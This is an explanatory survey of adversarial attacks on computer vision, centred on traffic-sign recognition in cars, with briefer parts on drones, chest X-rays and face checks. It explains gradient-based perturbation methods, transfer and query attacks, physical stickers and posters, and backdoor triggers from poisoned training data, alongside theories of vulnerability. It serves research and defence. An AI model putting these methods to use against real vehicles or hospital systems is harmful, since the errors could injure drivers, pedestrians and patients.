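# Adversarial perturbations that mislead vision systems in safety-critical settings, and what diverse training and adversarial testing can do about them

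## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how does a machine read a road sign?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example or adversarial sample. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change may be a faint adjustment to its pixels, a sticker on the object in front of the camera, or a light shining on that object. A person looking at the same scene usually reads it correctly, whether or not they notice something odd. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the idea back through work on spam filters in 2004. Research on images grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a general method for building adversarial examples against neural networks.

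In the best-known case, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, shaped to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. A model they had trained to read signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45". Human drivers routinely recognise vandalised stop signs and stop. Following a sign through the equipment that reads it helps explain how a machine can get this wrong.

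### From light to brakes

Traffic sign recognition is the vehicle function that finds and reads road signs in camera images. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States have it.

The process starts when light reflects off the sign into a camera behind the windshield. Stickers, printed posters, projected images and laser beams all alter this light, and so alter every later step. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on vehicle cameras, traces most published attacks to this first step. It appeals to attackers because they never have to touch the car.

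Next, a lens focuses the light onto a sensor, which turns it into numbers. Sensors differ from eyes in ways an attacker can use. The usual automotive type responds to near-infrared light, which is invisible to people but shows up in the image as red, purple or magenta. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used this to make sign-reading models fail in the dim conditions of dawn or night. The same type of sensor also records an image line by line, not all at once. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) exploits that timing with a light that flickers at close to the sensor's rhythm, which can leave coloured stripes across the sign in the image even though a bystander notices none. Other researchers have disturbed lenses with sound and sensors with electromagnetic interference.

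An image processor then cleans up the raw data. Each point on the sensor usually records only one colour, so the processor fills in the other two. It also reduces noise and resizes the picture for the model. Resizing discards pixels, and an attacker who can predict which ones will remain can hide content that appears only in the smaller picture. Kühr and colleagues found four attacks on this stage, two of which require the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software. Across their survey, attacks on later stages tend to do more damage but are harder to carry out.

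The resized image goes to the model that finds and labels signs. A purely digital perturbation alters the image's pixel values in software at this point.

A car acts on a stream of images, and its software links the detections from one image to the next. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for a few seconds at most, but Wang and colleagues found that three of the four production cars they tested kept detections of signs for much longer. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared the detection only after passing the sign's position.

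Because of this memory, a hiding attack, which makes a system miss an object that is there, has to work at every moment when the car might register the sign. An appearing attack, which makes a system report an object that is not there, has to work only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to register a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each chance gets through all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An appearing attack that works 10% of the time on each chance succeeds at least once about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Real camera frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted) means little without knowing whether the researchers counted images or whole drives. The memory may also partly explain why most of the published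 attacks that Wang's team tried on cars failed.

The last step is to show the driver a symbol. According to Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, it appears on the instrument cluster, the infotainment screen and the head-up display. The timing depends on the sign. In the cars that Wang's team tested, a new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, which is sensible because the limit does not apply before then.

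In more automated vehicles, the result affects how the car drives as well as what appears on a screen. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the vision system passes a list of objects, with positions, speeds and labels, to software that plans a path, which in turn determines the throttle, steering and brakes. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) points out that a vision error can carry through to the controls with little or no human oversight. Some driving models go straight from camera images to driving actions, which may leave no list of objects for anyone to check.

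### Scores, labels and boxes

A classifier is a model that assigns one label to a whole image, which it receives as a list of numbers. The classifiers in the stop-sign experiment used images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each classifier multiplies and adds these numbers through several layers to produce one score for each possible label (17 kinds of sign, in one of the two classifiers). It then outputs the label with the highest score.

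The network learns to recognise road signs from examples, without a hand-written rule such as "stop signs are red octagons". In this process, called supervised learning, engineers give the network a large set of labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the right labels tend to score highest. Training rewards only correct labels on those images. If some texture or patch of contrast happens to separate stop signs from speed limit signs in them, the network may come to rely on it, whether or not a person would. The 17-label classifier had a clean accuracy of 91%, meaning that it labelled 91% of unaltered test images correctly. Clean accuracy does not predict how the classifier will perform when someone deliberately searches for images it gets wrong.

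A road sign fills only a small part of a car's view, so the car needs more than a classifier. It needs a detector, which finds objects in a scene and labels each one. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose boxes that might contain an object and then classify what is in them. Others, such as YOLO, do both in a single pass. One version of YOLO, described in lecture slides from the University of Washington, divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one score for whether it holds an object, and 80 scores for what the object is, for a total of 425 numbers per cell and 153,425 for the image. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to lower the "stop sign" score in every box that might otherwise detect it.

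The difference between classifiers and detectors caused an early dispute. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on the images and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as they found ordinary ones. Lu's team attributed this to the original experiment's cropping each image down to the sign and resizing it before classification, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the sticker pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled, with some of the surrounding scene included.

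They were right about those stickers, but the "(currently)" in their title was a sensible qualification. Eykholt's group soon extended its method to YOLO, and NIST describes another attack, ShapeShifter, that other researchers designed specifically to evade detectors. Their broader objection has held up better. Cars don't work by classifying neatly cropped pictures of signs, so a successful attack on a classifier is weak evidence about a vehicle.

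### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

The basic problem fits in a line of notation. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for a small $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{(any wrong answer will do)}$$

or

$$f(x+\delta) = y^{*} \quad \text{(only the wrong answer } y^{*} \text{ will do).}$$

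A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign. The corresponding attacks on a detector are hiding attacks, which make the system miss an object, and appearing attacks, which make it report an object that isn't there.

Researchers define "small" by a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker is allowed in a test. A typical budget lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. This is only a rough approximation of "too small to notice", and it doesn't work for a sticker, which changes a few pixels greatly and leaves the rest alone. Physical attacks are therefore limited in other ways. Eykholt's team confined the change to the surface of the sign and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

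Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no access to its internals, and NIST calls everything in between "gray-box". White-box tests are mainly useful for finding out how badly a model could fail. A black-box attacker may be able to send the model many images and learn from its answers, and recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 tries. The attacker can instead build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is the realistic case for cars on sale, because manufacturers keep their models closed.

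Attackers also differ in what they can access, which Gupta and Passerone divide into inputs, models and training data. Altering an input can take as little as a printed patch placed in view of the camera. Tampering with training data generally requires inside access to the developer's systems, but it lets the attacker plant a backdoor trigger. This is a pattern that the model learns to respond to in a way the attacker chose, while behaving normally when the pattern is absent.

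The discussion below focuses mostly on three ways to mislead a model. Adversarial samples contain changes to pixels, objects or light that shift a model's scores. Lookalike characters, the basis of the homograph attack, look the same to people as the letters they replace but have different codes for a machine. Steganographic encoding hides data in an image so that people do not notice it. Visible text can also mislead a model that handles both images and text.

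### When nobody is attacking

Sign recognition also fails when no one is attacking it. In *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, Honda warns owners that the system can fail because of low sun, fog, dirt on the camera, or signs that are faded, bent, shadowed or covered in mud or snow. A heavy load in the back can also cause problems by tilting the car. The system may show a speed limit meant for an exit lane, or mistake a similar-looking signboard for a sign. Volvo Cars' *Road Sign Information limitations* lists outdated map data among other problems, since in some markets Volvo's system works only in combination with a map.

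Snow and a deliberate attack can both put the same wrong number on the driver's display. Where snow lands on a sign doesn't depend on the model reading it, so an engineer can drive through a few winters and estimate how often snow causes mistakes. An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail, however rare such inputs are in ordinary driving, and can then reuse it. A low failure rate in normal traffic is therefore weak evidence that the system will withstand deliberate attacks.

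Distribution shift is the usual name for a difference between the training data and the conditions of use that no attacker has arranged. It can occur together with an attack. Gupta and Passerone treat weather, lighting and blocked views as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, not as attacks in themselves.

### Drones, hospitals and identity checks

Most of this literature is about cars, but the same weakness appears wherever a model takes input from a camera or scanner. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents a physical attack on camera-based target tracking, which drones use to follow a person or vehicle. This "distance-pulling" attack draws the drone closer to its target.

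In medicine, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that changes to chest X-rays too small to see led to wrong diagnoses. The limit on the size of the changes was 0.021, which is about 5 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such work. Unlike someone putting a sticker on a road sign, the attacker would need access to the hospital's equipment, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests this could come through compromised scanners, storage systems or networks.

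Access control has the clearest record of people trying to fool vision systems for gain. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else. Fraudsters have mostly used simpler methods. According to NIST, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes, photographs and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

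## How can a change too small to notice alter a model's answer?

An attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 color image at once. If each change shifts the classifier's score slightly in the same direction, the shifts can add up to a different answer, while a person sees at most a faint graininess. Attackers work out which way to change each number using the same calculus that developers use to train the model.

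### Following the gradient

Training uses a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss and written $L$. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. For every weight in the network, the training software calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient, and each round of training uses it to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

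An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the slope of the error with respect to each pixel value. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value. Raising a value increases the error if its entry is positive, and lowering it increases the error if the entry is negative. One backward pass through the network produces all 3,072 entries.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as a search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Using a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, they found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left about half the digits correctly labelled,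 although people could hardly read the noisy digits.

A much cheaper method followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the adversarial example and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the slopes because the budget limits each pixel value separately, and changing one value by less would not allow a larger change to another. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the last step is to clip any value that has left the valid range of 0 to 255.

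The method is crude but effective. Changing each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range made one digit-reading network misread 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change that large because the images are nearly black and white. Goodfellow's team fooled a much bigger network on a colour photograph by changing each pixel by no more than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record.

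The slopes are only accurate close to the starting image, so one large step can overshoot. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any pixel value that has moved outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8, a value that began at 100 and has reached 111 goes back to 108. For a targeted attack, the attacker takes steps that reduce the loss for the desired wrong label. Attackers often repeat the whole process from several random starting points within the budget.

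Madry's team found that runs of projected gradient descent from different starting points tended to end at similar levels of loss. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) explains that they argued from this that no other attack relying only on gradients was likely to do much better. The argument is reasonable but isn't a proof, and a stronger attack may still succeed on an image where projected gradient descent fails. Measured robust accuracy (the share of test images a model still gets right under a stated attack and budget) is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Projected gradient descent also supplies the images for adversarial training, and attacks on printed signs adapt it by averaging the gradient over many viewpoints.

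### Why small changes add up

A very simple model is enough to see where the power comes from. Suppose it multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker can move each value by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. If every move matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

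Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each move. Most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017,$$

which is about 55 times smaller. The two altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel value.

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a stop sign. The aligned change, which shifts the score by 0.96, can then lower the model's confidence from 62% to 38%, while the random change typically moves it by less than half a percentage point. A model can therefore cope very well with sensor noise and still fail against someone who knows how to change the image, and testing it with random changes is very unlikely to reveal the failure.

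The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of pixel values. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived the same scaling for linear classifiers in general. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388.

A linear model is a simplification because its gradient is the same for every image. A real network's gradient differs from one image to the next and changes as the attack alters an image, which is why taking many small steps helps. The example also assumes weights of 0.01 without explaining why training would produce weights that let such faint patterns matter.

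Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, point out that almost every classifier, including the best one theoretically possible, does worse against aimed changes than against random ones. The factor of 55 therefore doesn't show that neural networks are unusually fragile. Something else has to explain why they fail on changes much smaller than those that would trouble a person.

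### Why do the weak directions exist?

Goodfellow's team argued that most modern networks are close enough to linear to share the weakness of the simple sum above. These networks consist largely of units that pass a positive input straight through and block a negative one, because such units are easy to train. The team found that once they moved an image far enough in the right direction, it stayed misclassified over a wide range of distances, whereas Szegedy's group had pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" scattered among ordinary images. A different type of network, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has stored, generalises poorly and still got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%.

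A network made of these units is a patchwork of exactly linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly by counting how many pieces a straight line from an image passes through. Lines in the attack direction passed through more pieces than lines in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same piece. The paper concludes that the result falsifies the linear explanation, but a looser version could still hold, since a score can climb steadily across many small bends.

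Other researchers attribute the problem to high dimension itself. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident, and repeated this many times. For a standard network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any point, so a picture of a dog is almost always close to something the network labels a cat. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, had equally large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

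Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had around 250 dimensions, and the generated images started to look like horses, dogs or deer for only a few classes. The method may exaggerate this pattern. Random noise already varies in every dimension, so if a slight change to noise is enough to make a network answer "cat", the images generated this way will almost automatically form a very high-dimensional collection. Dimension and distance, the two quantities that Salvatore and colleagues relate, are therefore less independent than they seem. Training for robustness may also lower the dimension as a side effect.

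Part of a network's vulnerability seems to exist before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, a standard design for images, when their weights are random rather than learned. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this line of theory.

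#### Patterns that people do not use

What training adds was the subject of the most revealing experiment in this debate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the right label, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything predictive. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they called a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label:

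$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0.$$

The feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Features that pass the first test but fail the second may be why tiny changes can alter a model's answer. To find out whether such features exist, the team took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a random target class for each image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and then relabelled it to match. A person looking through the new training set would see a dog marked "cat", a ship marked "frog" and so on, and the labels would seem useless.

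They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10% and training on the original images gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would do worse than guessing. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7%. Only the perturbations linked the training images to the correct answers, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

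This is strong evidence that such features exist, but not that they explain every adversarial example. In the random version, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that leaked into the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that another researcher had built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. The results for random networks also suggest that these features are not the full explanation, since those networks have no learned patterns to exploit.

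The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from the experiment that people may fail to use these patterns because of limits in human eyesight or cognition. On that reading, a network that relies on them is doing what it was trained to do, which is to predict labels. Its users also wanted it to ignore changes they can't see, but the training objective didn't include that requirement.

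#### Features that share the same units

A newer set of explanations looks inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, then reading out feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

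The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images it stays small because few features are active at once. An attacker can faintly activate many features, chosen so that their interference all pushes in the same direction. These small contributions then add up, as they did in the earlier sum over pixels.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made these networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network, so in a full-sized image classifier they could test only whether this training reduced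 superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small network using only the overlaps between its features. The attacks that projected gradient descent found closely matched this prediction. When the network had room to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

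Their results on photographs are more mixed. When the team forced ten classes through two units, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten units the correlation fell to 0.16. Common training settings can unintentionally squeeze a network in a similar way, so the mechanism may matter in practice. But the team claims only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

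Gao's team at the University of Iowa presented a related theory at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Their simplest case has $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. Any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest stored point can withstand any change up to half that distance, which is about 39 in 3,072 dimensions. A trained linear network has to output 1 for the right label and 0 for all the others, so it can rely only on the part of each point that doesn't overlap with the rest. In 3,072 dimensions, each point has a length of about 55, but that part has a length of about 1, and an attacker only has to change that part. Ziqing Lu, one of the lead authors, described the trained network as "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features" in a University of Iowa statement (2026).

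In this setting, the network withstands a change only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as large as the best classifier could. Gao and colleagues prove versions for deeper and non-linear networks, and report a good match with measurements on networks trained on photographs. They present the theory as a rival to that of Ilyas's team because it attributes the fault to the network rather than the data. But photographs aren't random points, and nobody knows the best possible classifier for them, so the proofs don't justify calling this fault "the root cause".

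Researchers keep proposing new explanations. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that networks that are easy to compress have a few highly sensitive directions. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews half a dozen theories and proposes another, based on directions inside a network that normally carry little signal.

Many of these theories are compatible. High dimension explains how tiny changes can add up, the Ilyas experiment identifies some of what they add up to, and superposition is one way this could happen inside the network. The theories differ mainly in the remedies they imply. If the fault lies in the data, filtering it or changing the training objective should help. If it lies in how networks pack features together, a robust network may have to be larger or somewhat less accurate.

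### Attacking a model from the outside

The attacks described so far require the model's weights, which the attacker uses to calculate gradients. An attacker without the weights can build adversarial examples on a different model, because examples that fool one model can also fool another. This is called transfer. Szegedy's team fed adversarial examples built on one digit-reading network to five others, which got from 2% to 87% of them wrong. The highest rates were between simple linear models. Goodfellow's team trained twelve networks that differed only in their random settings and combined their answers. An attack built on just one of the twelve made the combined answer wrong 87.9% of the time, nearly as often as an attack built on all of them (91.1%).

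The linear example helps explain why an attack can transfer between two models that aren't alike. Their weights only have to agree in sign slightly more often than not. Suppose they agree for only 60% of the pixel values. A perturbation aimed at the first model then shifts the second model's score by a fifth of 0.96, or about 0.19, which is still eleven times the typical effect of random noise.

Models trained on similar data are likely to respond alike to the same perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that they learn similar weights, and Ilyas and colleagues that they pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas's team trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Attacks made on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how often attacks transferred between small networks by changing the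 training data. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the data left each network free to arrange its features in its own way, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Someone attacking a closed system can't measure beforehand how closely its features match those of a substitute model, so a high success rate on the substitute is a poor guide to success on the real target.

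An attacker who can send images to the target and see its scores has another option, which is to estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to change one pixel value at a time and watch the score, but even a 32-by-32 image would need thousands of queries. It is cheaper to change all the values at once in a random direction $u$, try the opposite direction as well, and average over $k$ such pairs:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i$$

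Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the test changes. The average adds directions that raise the loss and subtracts those that lower it, so it gradually comes to resemble the true gradient. The attacker then takes a step and repeats the process. The estimate can be rough because getting somewhat more than half the signs right is already useful, which is also why transfer works. This helps explain why recent attacks need so few queries.

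Hiding the scores makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong answer.

### Do the changes affect people too?

Researchers usually define adversarial examples on the assumption that they don't fool people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by showing people various adversarial images and asking them to guess the label a machine had given each one. People did much better than chance on most of the images. However, some of the images were obviously strange, and guessing a machine's label is a different task from saying what the picture shows. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated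 the work with tighter control over the choice of images and answers, and agreement between people and machines fell to near chance. Much of the earlier agreement seems to have come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used fainter changes and asked a better question. Participants viewed two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for instance, a cat, though neither showed one. One version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat". The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255, and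 nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments of this type.

People chose the same version as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the maximum perturbation size. In one experiment, both versions carried a perturbation aimed at a wrong class, such as "sheep" in one and "chair" in the other. People still tended to choose the version perturbed toward the class they were asked about, so reduced clarity alone can't explain the effect.

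People appear to pick up some of the same patterns as networks but give them far less weight. A change that sways only a few people in a hundred on a forced choice can reverse a network's answer. Even so, these results count somewhat against the idea that networks use patterns wholly foreign to human vision.

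## How do attacks work on real signs, with print or with light?

An attacker who alters an image file can set every pixel value exactly, but one who wants to mislead a passing car can only change what is in front of its camera. Distance, weather and the camera then affect how that change appears in the image, so a perturbation that works perfectly in a file usually loses much of its effect on a real sign. Perturbations that still work there tend to be larger and coarser, and so easier to notice, unless the attacker uses light that people can't see.

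### Why a pixel-perfect change fails in print

A road sign grows and tilts in the camera's view as the car approaches, so a pattern on it reaches the model at a different size and slant in every frame. Eykholt and colleagues describe several other obstacles. A digital attack can alter the whole picture, including the background, but on a street the attacker controls only the surface of the sign. Printers can't produce every colour, and they get others slightly wrong. A change of a few brightness levels may be too faint for the camera to register. Changing light and motion blur add to the difficulty.

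The simple model that adds up 3,072 weighted pixel values shows roughly how much blur and misalignment can weaken an attack. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels moved its score by 0.96 because every change matched the sign of its weight. Suppose the weights vary at random from pixel to pixel, and blur replaces each value with the average of a two-by-two block. Only a quarter of the change at each pixel is then the change designed for it, so the expected shift falls to 0.24. If the pattern instead lands one pixel too far to the left, it does no better than random noise, which typically moves the score by 0.017. Neighbouring weights in a trained network are probably more alike, so blur and misalignment should weaken real attacks less.

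Kurakin and colleagues printed digitally altered images and photographed them with a phone, and a model still misread some of the photographs. But Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) point out in *DARTS* that the experiment didn't account for changes in distance, angle or brightness, which a moving car can't avoid.

### Averaging over many views

The remedy is to stop designing the perturbation for one image. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced and used to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier under a range of conditions, looks for the perturbation with the best average result over many simulated views:

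$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L\big(t(x + M\cdot\delta),\, y^{*}\big)\right] + \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the sign, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $y^{*}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is low when the model gives that label a high score. $T$ is the range of changes the picture might undergo between the sign and the model, and $t$ is one of them drawn at random, such as a tilt combined with a drop in brightness. The mask $M$ is 1 on the sign and 0 elsewhere, so the perturbation leaves the background unchanged. The last term penalises large perturbations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

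The software can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a random batch of views, applies the same perturbation to all of them and averages the gradients. If changing a pixel helps the attack at one angle and hurts it at another, the effects cancel out. The changes that remain are mostly patches of colour that still push the model towards the wrong label after blurring and tilting. This largely explains why physical adversarial examples look like blotches or stickers, while digital ones look like faint grain.

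Research groups adapt the method to their materials. Eykholt's team didn't trust simulated views alone, so they also used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Sitawarin's team favored perturbations above a minimum size, because very faint ones can disappear in printing and filming.

Even with averaging, a perturbation works less reliably when viewing conditions change. Sitawarin's team altered company logos so that a classifier would label them as traffic signs. The attack produced the intended label for 85.7% of the logos when the image files were fed directly to the classifier, but for only 65.1% under random changes of tilt, brightness and size. Both tests were done digitally, without printed signs.

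### The stop-sign stickers and the detector dispute

The stickers on the stop sign came from an early version of this method. Eykholt's team designed them with full knowledge of the small 17-label classifier. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The classifier gave the intended wrong label for all 15 photographs. Another set of stickers, laid out like graffiti lettering, succeeded in 10 of 15 photographs.

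For the road test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 miles per hour. They checked every tenth frame of the video, and the classifier labelled 84.8% of these frames "Speed Limit 45". It labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame they checked. A similar set of stickers made a second small classifier, trained mostly on German signs, output "Speed Limit 80" for 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

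Some of these attacks succeeded by small margins. In one of the 15 photographs, the classifier assigned 37% confidence to "Speed Limit 45" and 31% to "Stop". A system that acts only on high-confidence classifications might have ignored several of these misclassifications.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers cropped the sign out of every frame by hand so that it matched the pictures they had used to design the stickers. When they later cropped the images semi-randomly, the average targeted success rate fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

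Lu's team had pointed to this cropping to explain why two standard detectors still detected the altered signs. The random crops support part of their explanation, since slightly changing the frame around the sign eliminated a quarter or more of the attack's targeted successes. But the classifiers still almost never gave the right answer, so cropping can't fully explain the result. The stickers also weren't designed for the detectors, which were different models. Lu's experiment therefore can't show whether the attack failed because detectors work differently from classifiers or because it didn't transfer to new models.

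Attacks designed for detectors later succeeded, but Sitawarin's team reports that the early ones against the R-CNN family needed large changes to the sign. This suggests that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers.

### Logos and posters that a machine reads as signs

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a traffic sign classifier by altering logos and plain coloured discs rather than signs. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it gave every picture one of 43 German sign labels. This is fairly harmless for an ordinary logo, because the label changes with the viewing angle and the confidence is usually low, and a sensible system discards such readings. The team altered the logos and discs until the classifier gave them one chosen label steadily and with high confidence, so they pass the checks meant to filter out false signs.

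In a driving test, a camera behind a car's windshield filmed printed posters as the car approached at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away. A simple program looked for circular shapes in the video and passed them to the classifier. The classifier gave altered discs the attacker's intended label in 96.5% of the frames in which the program found a sign. The rate was 92.8% for altered traffic signs and 52.5% for altered logos.

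These percentages cover only two posters of each type, which the team picked because they did well in simulation. Frames in which the program found no sign don't count as failures. Selection had a clear effect in tests on a second classifier that the attacker had not studied. Only 3.3% of the full collection of altered discs got the intended label when the team fed them in as image files, while the best printed disc, filmed from the car, got it in 97.7% of frames. An attacker needs only one poster that works, so the high figure is reason for concern, but it is weak evidence of how often such attacks transfer.

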